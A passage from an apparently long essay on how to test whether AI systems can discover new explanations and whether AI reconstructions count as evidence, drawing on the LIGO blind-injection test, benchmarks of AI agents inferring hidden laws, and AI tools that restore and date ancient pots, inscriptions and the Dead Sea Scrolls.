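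Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models cannot pass the Einstein test because they lack *abduction*, the ability to invent a new explanation for something surprising. They are good at *induction*, which finds general patterns in many examples, and are quickly becoming good at *deduction*, which works out what follows from given premises. In a letter to a friend, Einstein drew abduction as a jump from experience to a set of axioms, from which the rest of a theory follows by deduction.

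Zahavy argues that neither induction nor deduction could have produced general relativity. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that objects of different mass fall at the same rate, as Newton's theory requires, and the one known anomaly was Mercury's orbit. An inductive system that learns by reducing its errors would therefore have had almost none to reduce. Deduction could not supply the premises because it starts from them. Einstein got his main premise by imagining that a man falling from a roof would not feel his own weight. Zahavy concludes that an AI would need something similar, such as a simulated physical world in which it can try things out.

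Zahavy grants that a modern language model could plausibly have derived general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. It might also have caught the 1913 mistake that delayed Einstein by two years, when his collaborator Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but wrongly rejected them.

The argument is a good explanation of why general relativity is a hard case, but a less convincing proof that language models can't make such a leap at all. Einstein may have needed to imagine the sensation of falling, but other discoverers might not. People had also written a great deal about falling, lifts and weight. Zahavy says that an AI could notice the conflict between Newton's instantaneous gravity and the newer theory of electromagnetic fields, which was one of Einstein's reasons for looking for a new theory.

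The failures of vintage models to discover relativity are very weak evidence about whether language models can make leaps, because models this weak would fail either way. On a multiple-choice test of schoolchildren's science, where guessing gets about 25 per cent, GPT-1900 scored 36.7 per cent and TypewriterLM 43.3 per cent. If the chance of failure is 100 per cent on Zahavy's view that language models cannot make leaps, and 99 per cent on the opposite view, the likelihood ratio is 1.01, so a failure barely favours Zahavy's view.

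Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues ran a more informative test. According to 张, they gave an AI model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different wrong law of gravity for each system. It had plenty of data and the true law was simple, so it failed at an easier task than Einstein's. The result supports Zahavy's warning, at least for a model trained on orbits, that a system can predict well without finding the underlying principle.

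A later result makes a sharp distinction between deduction and invention harder to defend. In May 2026 an AI refuted a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. Mullainathan called this real conceptual progress because the AI had introduced some small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force. But the AI was also combining ideas already in the mathematical literature, and it could reach the answer without changing the axioms of mathematics, so the refutation does not contradict Zahavy outright.

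Nobody can currently settle the matter by testing a strong model on relativity, because every strong model was trained on text about it. Larger vintage models, which are trained only on old text, would help. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, though collecting more text also creates more chances for later material to leak in.

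The dispute over whether AI can produce new ideas matters less for most questions about the past than it does in physics. Explaining why people left a town rarely requires a new axiom. Drought, war and disease are familiar causes, and the hard part is finding out which was responsible. An AI that could only recombine known ideas might still propose the right answer.

### Registering a prediction before the dig

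Evidence that nobody has seen yet is much easier to keep from a model. Before an excavation starts, researchers can have an AI predict from its theory what they will find, and they can deposit the prediction in a public registry that records the date. They can use the strongest model available, because no training data contains the result.

Researchers should specify where to look, what would count as finding the predicted evidence, and how probable the find is under the AI's theory and under each serious rival. They should also specify how long to search before counting the prediction as failed. Shubin and Daeschler needed several seasons in the Arctic to find Tiktaalik, but without a time limit, researchers could always explain a failure by saying they hadn't searched long enough. They should also save the exact model, the prompt and any web searches the model made, so that others can check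 whether it could have read about an early find in the local news.

Suppose an AI's theory that drought emptied a region's towns implies that towns without reservoirs were abandoned first. For each of ten pairs of unexcavated towns, the AI registers which one it expects to have emptied earlier. Because dates are uncertain and some towns had other troubles, each prediction has only, say, an 80 per cent chance of being correct even if the theory is right. If reservoirs made no difference, the chance is 50 per cent. Provided the pairs are independent, eight correct predictions out of ten then give a likelihood ratio of about 7, and ten out of ten would give about 110.

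Those figures assume that someone without the theory could only guess. Arunkumar and colleagues found that guessing was the wrong baseline for economic growth, and it may be wrong here too. If small towns usually emptied first and also tended to lack reservoirs, a simple rule based on size would predict nearly as well as the drought theory. Researchers should register the simple rule's predictions alongside the AI's and check whether the AI's are more accurate. They should also register every prediction the AI makes, for the same reason they should count its discarded hypotheses.

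Testing a prediction against a telescope's data release takes more care than testing it against a dig, because the images may have been on the project's computers for a year before the public sees them, and team members may have shown early results at conferences. A prediction about a part of the sky that the telescope has not yet observed avoids this problem.

The main drawback is that digging is slow. Finding *Tiktaalik* took five years from the first expedition, while an AI could write thousands of predictions in an afternoon. Excavators can test only a few of them, so they should start with the ones where the AI's theory and its best rival differ most.

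## Testing the AI on cases whose answer is known

Registering a prediction only helps if someone can check it. When nobody can check a claim, researchers can still test the method that produced it on other cases. In a *known-answer test*, the testers know the true answer but withhold it from whoever or whatever is applying the method. For example, an archaeologist might send a dating laboratory a piece of wood from a tree with a recorded felling date and not tell the laboratory the date.

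Researchers could simulate 200 abandoned towns, 100 emptied by drought and 100 by other causes, and show an AI only the traces each town would have left. If the AI attributes 80 of the drought towns and 20 of the others to drought, a drought verdict has a likelihood ratio of 80 ÷ 20 = 4. When the AI later gives that verdict for a real town, it turns even odds of drought into 4 to 1, provided the simulated towns were similar enough to the real one. If the AI had attributed 70 of the other towns to drought, the ratio would be about 1.1, and the verdict would be almost no evidence of drought. A test with only drought towns would not reveal this difference, because the AI would be right 80 per cent of the time in both cases.

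### LIGO's false signal

In 2010, physicists searching for gravitational waves ran a known-answer test on themselves. Einstein's theory predicts these ripples in spacetime, but nobody had yet detected one directly. The search used the LIGO observatory's detectors in Washington State and Louisiana and the Virgo detector in Italy. Each detector measures tiny changes in the distance between mirrors several kilometres apart.

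The physicists agreed that a small team could secretly add false signals by nudging the mirrors. Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein, who both worked on the search, recall in Nautilus that about five people knew the secret and that much of the top management did not. The analysts knew that the team might add false signals, but not whether it would, or how many, when, or of what kind. The team left a record in data channels that everyone else had promised not to open, and the director of the LIGO Laboratory carried the answer in an envelope.

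On 16 September 2010 the software reported a loud signal with the rising "chirp" that physicists expected from two dense stars spiralling together. Nine people discussed it on a call for half an hour and then requested observations of that part of the sky from robotic telescopes. The collaborations spent the next six months checking whether the signal was real.

*Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) describes how the researchers first estimated how often noise alone would produce such a match between detectors. As a null model, they shifted one detector's data in time by more than a wave would take to travel between the sites, so that any remaining match had to be accidental. With a hundred shifts, they could show only that such a match would happen less than once in 23 years. They then tried every shift that was a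 multiple of five seconds on four months of data, which simulated about 200,000 years of observation, and found five matches at least as strong, or one in 40,000 years. Because they had searched six categories of event, they multiplied this rate by six, which gave about one false alarm in 7,000 years.

The analysts also looked for causes on Earth, but seismometers, magnetometers and other sensors had recorded nothing that could explain the signal. The Louisiana detector had produced a burst of noise nine seconds before the stars apparently merged, but the signal was still there after the analysts removed the burst.

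The collaborations wrote a paper claiming "evidence for the direct detection" of gravitational waves, and voted unanimously that the work was good enough to announce. On 14 March 2011 the director opened the envelope in front of 300 people and revealed that the signal was fake.

The analysts had found the right event, but they thought it came from two black holes in the direction of the constellation Canis Major. The team had simulated a neutron star and a black hole elsewhere in the sky. According to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves*, the fault was in the injection software, which used an outdated model of the wave and had a sign error for one detector. Once the analysts allowed for these bugs, they easily recovered the correct source.

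This exercise tested people's judgment as well as the software, because they had to decide when to request telescope observations, which doubts to pursue and how much to claim. Kanner and Weinstein think the possibility of a fake also made everyone fairer. Enthusiasts had a reason to be careful, and people who thought the detectors were too weak to find anything had to take the signal seriously. When LIGO detected a real gravitational wave in September 2015, the physicists checked the secret channels, found no injection, and reused their checklist from 2010.

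But a single success is weak evidence of how often a method works. A search that finds only one signal in five would pass a single test 20 per cent of the time. To estimate the rate, Abadie and colleagues used software to add many simulated signals to the recorded data and counted how many their search recovered at each distance.

A test can also be inconclusive if the analysts learn the answer too early. An earlier false signal arrived while the ground was shaking at the Louisiana site, so a rule for discarding bad data excluded that period from the main search. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) reports that the analysts learned the answer before they had searched the discarded periods, so nobody knows whether they would have recognized the signal.

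A team that uses AI to interpret excavations could copy the 2010 exercise by mixing a few invented sites in with the real ones. The invented sites should not be identified to the AI or to the people who review its conclusions. This would also test the reviewers, who decide what to publish.

### Invented mechanisms in real datasets

LIGO's team put a false signal into real noise. Xie and colleagues did something similar in MechHypoBench, the test that showed a large gap between the mechanisms AI agents proposed and the true ones. Nobody knows for certain what produced a messy real dataset, and simulated data with a known cause are usually too tidy, so MechHypoBench combines the two.

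Xie and colleagues turned mechanisms from published papers into equations and paired each mechanism with an unrelated real dataset. The dataset supplied the conditions, such as the level of the factor under study, the surroundings, earlier exposure and the stage of the process. The equations then calculated the outcomes, with some added noise. The data therefore had the gaps and uneven sampling of real observations, but the testers knew exactly what had produced the outcomes. They also replaced the technical names so that an agent could not simply recall the paper.

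Each agent analysed part of the data and wrote an explanation in ordinary language. A separate AI read only the explanation and used it to make predictions about pairs of conditions that the agent had not seen. The two conditions in a pair differed in one respect, and the AI had to judge whether the outcome would rise, fall or stay the same. The score is the percentage of pairs it judged correctly. This method avoids comparing the explanation's wording with the true mechanism, which would have been unreliable because the same mechanism can be described in many ways.

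| Explanation given to the second AI | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True mechanism, with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| True mechanism, in words only | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol (best agent) | 64.9% | 50.8% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 59.2% | 43.8% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.7% | 28.8% |
| A mechanism that doesn't match the task | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| No explanation | 16.7% | 16.8% |

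Even the true mechanism, stated in words, would score only 83 to 88 per cent, so that is the fairest score to compare the agents with. The best agent scored 23 percentage points lower on the 120 easy tasks and 32 points lower on the 180 hard ones. AI-Scientist-v2, a system designed for research, did worse than the general-purpose Codex, even though both used the same model.

Claude Sonnet 5's explanations did worse on the hard tasks than an explanation of something unrelated. The test conditions may help explain this. Agents had 30 minutes, and each failed to give a valid answer on between 11 and 86 of the 300 tasks, which counted as having no explanation. The hard tasks were also ones where looking at each factor separately gives the wrong answer at least six times out of ten, so an agent that reported those simple trends would do worse than guessing.

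In a smaller trial on 40 tasks, Xie and colleagues gave two agents a summary of how the outcome varied with the conditions. Both agents improved by 10 points, even though the summary contained nothing that wasn't already in the data. Telling them to keep careful notes of their own findings added only about 2 points. The agents had evidently overlooked useful evidence, and researchers can help them by preparing such summaries before asking for an explanation.

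An important weakness of the scoring is that a wrong explanation can sometimes get full marks by implying the right directions of change.

### Right predictions from the wrong law

In 2025, Mullainathan and colleagues at Harvard and MIT tested a model on simulated planets. It predicted the planets' next positions accurately, but when they trained it further to give the force on each planet, the forces it gave did not follow Newton's law.

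This is not new. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) points out that Ptolemy described the bending of light fairly accurately even though he was wrong about how vision works.

Later work suggests that the 2025 result did not reflect a general limit on AI. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) describes Synthetic Universes, a project that gave a Claude Code agent tables of observations from simulated worlds. The agent could write programs and fit equations, and had to report the law behind the data. Some worlds obeyed a familiar law and others an altered version of it. In one altered world, gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.3 instead of 2. The tables used neutral names, so the agent was not told that it was looking at gravity.

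Chauhan scored each answer twice. A program first used the reported law to predict how the motion would continue and how it would proceed from a new starting point. A separate check then compared the law's form with that of the true law.

| World | Change to the familiar law | Runs graded | Predicted well | Found the true law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drag | Grows with speed to the power 1.6, not 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
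| Gravity | Falls with distance to the power 2.3, not 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Spring | Grows with stretch to the power 1.3, not 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Pendulum | Extra pull on wide swings | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In one drag run, the agent's own analysis favoured a power of about 1.54, close to the true 1.6. It reported ordinary drag anyway because that was simpler, and still passed both prediction tests. The tests could not distinguish the drag laws because drag slows everything down, so objects under different laws can move in much the same way.

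The gravity runs mostly went wrong in the opposite way. One agent noticed that the orbit's long axis was slowly turning, which shouldn't happen around a single attracting body under an inverse-square law, and worked out an exponent of about 2.30. Most of these agents' predictions still failed. Chauhan suggests that small errors in the other numbers built up over many orbits, though this explanation came after the results.

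Judging the agents only by their predictions would have favored the drag answers over the gravity answers, although most of the drag answers were wrong about the law. This matters for the historical sciences, which usually aim to find out what happened. A false theory of why people abandoned towns may predict the next few excavations well if all the sites are alike.

Synthetic Universes was built to test whether familiar knowledge gets in the way of using new evidence, but the test is unfinished. Chauhan planned 60 runs, half in familiar worlds and half in altered ones. Only 23 had been attempted when the paper appeared, and only two of the graded runs were in familiar worlds. Both succeeded, but two runs are far too few for a comparison, and Chauhan doesn't claim one. The results do show that this agent can succeed at either prediction or finding the law while failing at the other.

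Chauhan leaves three more graded runs, from two other kinds of world, out of the main conclusions. In one kind, agents kept finding a conserved quantity that the designer had not intended, so the intended answer was not the only correct one. LIGO's injection software also had bugs, and Xie and colleagues had to rebuild 17 of their mechanisms after scientists reviewed them. People who run known-answer tests should therefore check their own answers before blaming the method.

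### Four steps in three strange worlds

A single score also doesn't show which part of the reasoning failed. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) separated the reasoning into four steps. A model first read ten or twelve everyday observations from a strange world and proposed rules that explained them (induction). It then restated the rules precisely enough for someone else to use (formulation), applied them to new situations (prediction), and checked its own work for mistakes (review). Each step ran in a new session that received only the written answers from earlier steps, so the model could not rely on reasoning it hadn't written down.

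In the easiest world, an object moves at a steady speed while it is pushed and stops as soon as the push ends. The second world follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavy things fall faster and smoke rises because it belongs higher up. In the third, called Decay World, everything measurable about a closed system shrinks by 1 per cent a second, including the swing of a spring, the heat of a cup, the spin of a top and the size of an orbit.

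Zhang tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five times each in each world. To pass, a model had to get the first three steps right, and in the first two worlds its rules also had to be well organized. The models passed 6 of 15 trials in the first world, 6 in Aristotle's, and none in Decay World.

The models failed for different reasons even in the easiest world. Gemini went back to Newton's physics in four of its five trials. Claude always found the right rules but twice spoiled them when restating them. GPT-5.5 got every step right and failed three trials only because its rules were repetitive or badly organized. A researcher would handle these faults differently, since editing can fix GPT-5.5's rules but not a theory that starts from the wrong physics.

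In Decay World the models made 60 numerical predictions. All 60 had the right direction of change, which was easy to predict because everything in that world shrinks, but 23 had the wrong size. Most often this was because the calculation applied the decay to energy. If a spring's swing starts at 10 centimetres and shrinks by 1 per cent a second, it will be 3.7 centimetres after 100 seconds. If the energy shrinks at that rate instead, the swing will still be about 6 centimetres, because a spring's energy depends on the square of its swing. The models' answers stated the new rule in words but used the old physics in the calculations, so a reader who checked only the words would have missed the error.

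The models were worst at review. In 30 trials they made a mistake in at least one of the first three steps, and in 22 of these they reported none. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a model tends to miss errors that come from its own beliefs.

Some of Zhang's rules were harsh. A model could fail for using a forbidden word such as "friction", even to say there was no friction. Each model also had only five trials, and all three companies have since released newer models. The pass rates are therefore a rough guide at best, but the wrong numbers in Decay World and the failures of review are harder to dismiss.

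### Does success in an invented world carry over?

One objection to all these tests is that a method that works in an invented world may fail in the real one. Zhang's results lend this some support, because success rates did not carry over from one invented world to another. GPT-5.5 found acceptable rules in all ten trials in the first two worlds, but in only two of five in Decay World. Claude did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 in Aristotle's world but better in Decay World, where it succeeded in four of five trials. Zhang also used AI judges to mark the answers, and found that a judge's reliability in one world was a poor guide to its reliability in another.

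A test case needs to resemble the real case only in the ways that affect the method's errors. Wood of known age is a good test of radiocarbon dating for ancient charcoal, because carbon decays at the same rate in both. It is a poor test for seashells, which take up old carbon from the water and so look older than they are. Archaeologists know this because they understand how the method works. Nobody understands language models well enough to list everything that could cause their errors.

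An AI's errors probably depend on how much evidence survives, how biased the surviving evidence is, how many serious rival theories there are, and whether the textbook explanation is true. The last factor affects how to interpret tests with altered physical laws. Familiar knowledge is a handicap in a world where Newton was wrong, but as Chauhan acknowledges, it is usually a great help in the real one. These tests may therefore underestimate an AI that works on routine questions. They are more relevant when someone wants an AI to overturn an accepted view.

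Researchers can find out which features matter by changing one at a time. Chauhan designed an "Evidence Ladder" that keeps the law the same and makes the evidence gradually more informative. In the gravity world, the agent would see a longer stretch of the orbit with about the same number of measurements, so more of the slow turning would be visible. If the agent is responding to evidence, it should find the true law more often as the evidence improves. The 40 planned runs were also incomplete.

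Testers also need to check that the evidence could have revealed the answer. Chauhan proposes fitting both the familiar law and a more flexible one to the data, with a penalty for the extra flexibility, and then testing the flexible law on new motion. If a program given the right kind of law can't identify it from the data, the agent's failure to find it shouldn't count against the agent.

The same approach would work for the simulated towns. Researchers could start with well-preserved towns and gradually remove the traces that rot, erode or get looted. Suppose that with good preservation the AI identifies drought as the cause in 90 of 100 drought towns and 5 of 100 others, a ratio of 18. With as little evidence as survives at the real site, it identifies drought in 60 of the drought towns and 40 of the others, a ratio of 1.5. Only the second ratio applies to the real town, so an average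 over all the simulations would be misleading.

Some simulated towns should have a cause that isn't on the usual list, and some should have too little evidence for anyone to decide. The right answer for those undecidable towns is "unknown", and an AI that names a cause for them should lose marks. Different teams should design the towns independently, because if all the designers share a mistaken idea of what evidence drought leaves behind, an AI with the same idea will score very well.

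Real cases avoid the problem of invented traces. A historian who knows from letters and tax records why people left a town could give an AI only the archaeological evidence and ask it to explain their departure. Researchers can also hide part of a surviving artefact and ask an AI to restore it. But the AI may have read about the town or the artefact, unless it is a vintage language model. Famous cases with clear answers are also likely to be easier than those still in dispute. Using both kinds of test is therefore best, because invented worlds are new to the AI and real cases have realistic evidence. If an AI does well on both and its success hardly changes as the conditions vary, researchers have a decent argument for trusting it on a similar case whose answer is unknown. That argument is much weaker if the unsolved case lies outside the tested range.

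### What a failure would mean

Shalyt and colleagues see another use for invented worlds. AI has not yet produced a rival to general relativity or to the standard theory of particle physics. They say this could be because AI lacks some ability, such as judging which strange ideas are worth pursuing for years, or because there are no more simple, testable theories to find. They think it is too early to announce the end of theoretical physics, although people have not found such a theory for decades either.

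They propose trying AI systems on artificial worlds with hidden laws, or on the Einstein test. If an AI also fails these tests, we can learn little about physics from its failure in the real world, because it would probably have failed whether or not there was a theory to find. If it passes them but keeps failing in the real world, they say the remaining theories may be too complex or impossible to test by experiment.

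This inference is reasonable but incomplete. Designers of artificial worlds usually give them a simple law and observations good enough to reveal it. An AI may succeed only because of this help, so its later failure could still be due to its own limitations. Designers could partly address this by including worlds whose laws need an unfamiliar kind of mathematics, and worlds with no simple law at all. If the AI still found the difficult laws, and reported when there was no simple law to find, its failure to find a new theory of gravity would be much better evidence about physics.

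The same reasoning applies to working out why a town was abandoned. Suppose an AI usually identifies the cause in simulated towns with plenty of evidence and usually answers "unknown" in those with too little. If it answers "unknown" for a real town, the most likely reason is that the surviving evidence can't settle the question, and archaeologists would do better to look for more evidence than to ask a different AI.

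## Whether an AI reconstruction or simulation counts as evidence

Suppose an archaeologist digs up half a pot in the abandoned town, and an AI that has done well in known-answer tests reconstructs the missing half. The completed pot has a spout of a kind that potters made mainly on the coast. The archaeologist wants to conclude that the town traded with the coast, but the spout appears only in the AI's reconstruction.

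Khosrowi and Finn (2025), in *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?*, ask whether an AI that restores a broken pot or a damaged text produces evidence or only a hypothesis. If an AI-reconstructed spout is only a hypothesis, it gives archaeologists a reason to look for the missing piece, but if it is evidence, they can immediately use it to support claims about trade, much as they would an intact pot from the same layer.

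A standard Bayesian definition counts anything that should raise a claim's probability as evidence for it. Even a slightly reliable restoration qualifies, so this definition settles the question too easily. Khosrowi and Finn ask whether experts can learn something new about the past from a restoration, as they can from an excavation.

### Evidence that other evidence exists

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about computer simulations. Because a simulation only works out the consequences of what people put into it, sceptics regard its results as predictions, which themselves need evidence from the world. Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, holds that a simulation is an argument that a computer carries out, and rejects the idea that simulations produce knowledge by being experiments.

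Parker (2020), in *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation*, agrees that a simulation contains no information beyond its assumptions, but argues that its results can still be *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence that other evidence exists. When a pathologist tells a patient that a tumour is benign, the patient hasn't seen the test results and couldn't interpret them. But if the pathologist is nearly always right, the verdict is good evidence that the results point to a benign tumour, and therefore that the tumour is benign. In the same way, a forecast of 41°C gives a city official evidence that recent atmospheric measurements contain evidence of a heatwave.

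Whether such a result is new depends on who receives it. People who know their height, their weight and the formula for body mass index learn nothing new by doing the calculation, even if the answer surprises them. Parker describes an astronomer who uses a simulation to test whether an undiscovered planet could explain some odd orbits beyond Neptune. The astronomer is in nearly the same position, because she already accepts the equations in the program. The city official knows neither the measurements nor most of the physics, and so can learn something new.

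Parker's account also implies that a second doctor who has already read the test results correctly shouldn't treat the pathologist's verdict as a further reason to think the tumour is benign, because the verdict stands in for those results.

### AlphaPot and synthetic evidence

Khosrowi and Finn imagine a system called AlphaPot. Its makers collect a great many 3D scans of pots, then damage part of each scan, or break a real pot and rescan it. AlphaPot learns to predict what the undamaged pot looked like, and does well on test pots that weren't in its training data. Archaeologists then give it a pot whose missing pieces nobody has found.

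AlphaPot's restoration is at least higher-order evidence, because it indicates which shape the scans support. Khosrowi and Finn tentatively suggest that it could also be *synthetic evidence*, which would give new knowledge even to experts who had all the scans, because they can't extract the same patterns themselves. Climate scientists write the equations that a climate simulation solves, but nobody has equations for how Iberian potters shaped their pots, so AlphaPot has to find the regularities itself. On one philosophical view, a pattern doesn't exist until someone finds a way to describe things that brings it out. If so, AlphaPot creates patterns that weren't in the scans.

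The difference from Parker's account seems smaller than this suggests. Parker's patient might also have all the test results and be unable to interpret them. Even if AlphaPot creates new patterns, it creates them from the scans. A real spout from the next trench could contradict what archaeologists believed about the region's pottery, but AlphaPot is very unlikely to produce a spout unlike anything in its scans. If it did, archaeologists would probably call it a mistake.

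Stark (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the conjectural sciences*, is more sceptical, and argues that people often mistake machine-learning conjectures for reliable, repeatable results. Stark is mainly concerned with predictions about people, but the warning that what is true of most cases need not be true of a particular one also applies to pots, because some potters made unusual ones. The best response is to measure how often individual restorations are wrong.

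### Completing pots

*IberianVoxel*, by Navarro, Cintas and colleagues, describes a system for restoring pottery from southern Spain. The team took the outlines of 1,001 wheel-made pots and spun each around its axis to make a solid shape on a 32 × 32 × 32 grid. A program then broke each shape in 16 different ways. One neural network learned to complete the fragments while another learned to tell the completed pots from the originals, which pushed the first to make more convincing pots. The team used 704 pots for training and 297 for testing.

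They measured how closely each restoration overlapped with the original:

**Dice score = 2 × cells in both pots ÷ (cells in the restored pot + cells in the original)**

A perfect restoration scores 1. If two pots of 1,000 cells each share 700 cells, the score is 0.7, which was the reported average. Scores varied a lot between shapes. When restored from small fragments, the most common shape scored 0.82 and the rarest 0.47. This is a problem for the archaeologist with the spout, because a pot from far away is likely to be a rare shape in the local collection.

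Eleven archaeologists also rated ten completed pots, giving them an average of 2.1 out of 3 for quality and 3.9 out of 5 for Iberian style. These ratings don't show that the restorations were accurate, since an inaccurate restoration can still look Iberian. The training may even encourage such mistakes, because it rewards pots that look real.

Some of the restorations were lopsided, although pots made on a wheel should be symmetrical. Because of that symmetry, an archaeologist who has a fragment running from rim to base can work out the rest of the body without an AI, by rotating the fragment's outline. If the rim is missing, its shape has to come from other pots, so that part of the restoration is the most like a guess.

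### Restoring and dating inscriptions

Researchers test text restoration by hiding letters. In *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (2022), Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues hid between one and ten characters of undamaged Greek inscriptions and used their system, Ithaca, to restore them. Its first suggestion was right 62 per cent of the time, and the right answer was among its top 20 suggestions 78 per cent of the time.

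Aeneas, its successor for Latin, was trained on more than 176,000 inscriptions. Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) reports that the model's top 20 suggestions included the right text for 73 per cent of gaps of up to ten characters, and for 58 per cent when the length of the gap was unknown. Aeneas picked the right Roman province out of 62 in 72 per cent of cases, and its dates fell within 13 years of the ranges historians had given.

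Google DeepMind also had 23 historians work on 60 inscriptions, first alone and then with help from Aeneas. According to ZME Science's *Google's DeepMind builds AI that helps archaeologists piece together Roman writings*, Aeneas's predictions cut the historians' character error rate from 39 to 21 per cent, which was lower than Aeneas's own rate. The historians did not improve on Aeneas's dates. Whalen reports average dating errors of 31 years for the historians alone, 13 for Aeneas alone and 14 for the two together.

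The historians might have done better alone under other conditions. Evans (2025), in *AI for the ancient world*, notes that they ranged from master's students to professors and worked under a time limit. A specialist with more time and a good library would probably make fewer mistakes. The historians' confidence also rose by 44 per cent, which is an improvement only if they became more confident about the right answers. An outside tester quoted by Whalen found that Aeneas got some names and numbers wrong, which is unsurprising because other soldiers' tombstones can suggest how an epitaph usually continues but not a particular soldier's name.

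Aeneas also lists similar inscriptions, which historians call parallels. This list is particularly useful higher-order evidence because a historian can read the parallels and judge them directly, and then no longer needs to trust Aeneas about them.

Aeneas's contribution to the debate about the date of the *Res Gestae*, the emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements, is harder to judge. In the University of Warwick's *AI meets antiquity*, Alison Cooley, a classicist who worked on the project, calls the text a demanding test because it contains irrelevant dates and misleading references to places. Aeneas gave two likely periods, 10–1 BC and, with more confidence, AD 10–20. Cooley told Futurism that this exactly reflected the current disagreement among scholars. The match is impressive but only weakly supports either date, because Aeneas was trained on dates that historians had assigned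 and may partly be reproducing their debate.

Assael and colleagues took more care to avoid this problem with Ithaca. Historians disagree about whether a group of Athenian decrees dates from before 446 BC or later, and many now favour the 420s. The team's database gave the earlier dates, so they removed the disputed decrees before training. Ithaca then dated them to 421 BC on average. But historians had also dated the inscriptions used for training, some of them perhaps with the newer view in mind, so Ithaca's result is not fully independent of theirs.

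### Dating the Dead Sea Scrolls

Enoch, a program that dates the Dead Sea Scrolls from their handwriting, measures surviving ink and doesn't fill in anything missing. Some of its makers had already called a similar handwriting analysis "new evidence" in *Artificial intelligence based writer identification generates new evidence for the unknown scribes* (Popović, Dhali and Schomaker, 2021), which reported a break between columns of the Great Isaiah Scroll. The word "evidence" is less controversial there than for a reconstruction, because anyone can measure the same columns again.

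Dating a scroll from its ink takes more inference than reading the text, and hardly any of the Dead Sea Scrolls carry a date. In *Dating ancient manuscripts using radiocarbon and AI-based writing style analysis*, Popović, Dhali and colleagues (2025) took radiocarbon samples from 30 manuscripts and used 24 of the results to train a program called Enoch. It analyses the curves of the ink and the shapes of letters, ignores what the text says, and estimates how likely each date is. To test it, the team repeatedly trained Enoch on all but one of the manuscripts and had it date the remaining one. Its dates differed from the radiocarbon dates by about 28 to 31 years on average.

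The team then used Enoch to date 135 other scrolls. Palaeographers, who study ancient handwriting, judged 79 per cent of the dates realistic, but they had co-written the study and knew which dates came from Enoch. They could instead have judged a mix of Enoch's dates and false ones without being told which were which. The team calculates that chance would almost never produce such a high share, but a more useful test would compare Enoch with a simple rule, such as giving every scroll in the same type of script the same date.

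Enoch's dates and the radiocarbon dates are both often older than the traditional ones, but they don't count as separate support for an older chronology, because Enoch was trained on the radiocarbon dates and would share any error in them. The team cleaned the samples to reduce the risk of such errors. Traditional palaeography also played a small part in the training, because a radiocarbon measurement sometimes fits two separate periods and the team used knowledge of the scripts to choose between them.

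Two biblical manuscripts show the difference between measuring a date and predicting one. Radiocarbon dating places a fragment of Daniel at 230–160 BC, which overlaps with the decade when scholars think the book was finished. A fragment of Ecclesiastes has only a prediction from the AI model Enoch, which places it in the third century BC, close to when scholars think the book's author lived. Popović and colleagues say their results establish both as the first known biblical fragments from their authors' time. That is reasonable for Daniel, but Enoch's date for Ecclesiastes is better treated as a promising hypothesis that radiocarbon dating could test.

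### Counting the same evidence twice

Restorations are especially misleading when someone counts them alongside the objects the AI learned from. Suppose 100 intact dedications survive from a Roman province, 80 ending with one formula and 20 with another. Fifty more have lost their endings. An AI trained on the intact stones restores the more common formula on all 50, because that is the best guess for each.

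| Dedications | Common formula | Other formula | Share with common formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 intact | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| 50 restored | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| All 150 | 130 | 20 | 87% |

A historian might then report that 87 per cent of 150 dedications used the common formula. But nobody has read any new endings, so the evidence is still 80 out of 100. If the AI had instead restored 40 common endings and 10 others, the share would have stayed at 80 per cent, but the historian would still have claimed 150 observations after making only 100.

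The mistake is even worse when the historian compares theories. Suppose one theory says that 80 per cent of worshippers used the formula and another says 60 per cent. Each real example of the formula favours the first theory by a factor of 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.33. If the historian treats the 50 restored endings as real examples, they appear to favour it by a factor of (0.8 ÷ 0.6)^50, or about 1.8 million. The correct factor is 1, because an AI trained on those 100 stones would have restored the same endings whichever theory was true.

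The restorations are still useful evidence about the individual stones. A translator who needs an ending for a damaged dedication can reasonably use the common formula and say it is probably right.

Popović and colleagues report a case that could lead to double counting. Two sets of fragments from the same scroll have separate catalogue numbers. The team trained their model, Enoch, on the radiocarbon date of one set, and Enoch then gave the other set a similar date. This suggests that Enoch responds to the handwriting, as it should. But anyone who cited the two dates as independent support for the scroll's age would be counting one radiocarbon measurement twice.

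Training data can also cause double counting. To get more training text, Assael and colleagues kept the restorations that editors had added in square brackets. Editors often base these on parallels, so Ithaca learned partly from earlier guesses. Its agreement with an editor may therefore be less independent than it looks. The problem will grow if AI restorations enter the databases that later systems learn from. A system trained on all 150 dedications would learn that the common formula appears 87 per cent of the time. Databases can prevent this by marking every restored letter, so that researchers can leave those letters out.

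### Experiments on a simulated past

Some researchers want to use AI to find out what would have happened if the past had been different. Data & Society's *Can We Run Experiments on History with AI?* (2026), part of a study of how scientists decide what to trust, describes a digital humanities scholar given the pseudonym Andrew. He asks how literature would have developed if a landmark novel had appeared ten years later or never, and calls this "experimental history".

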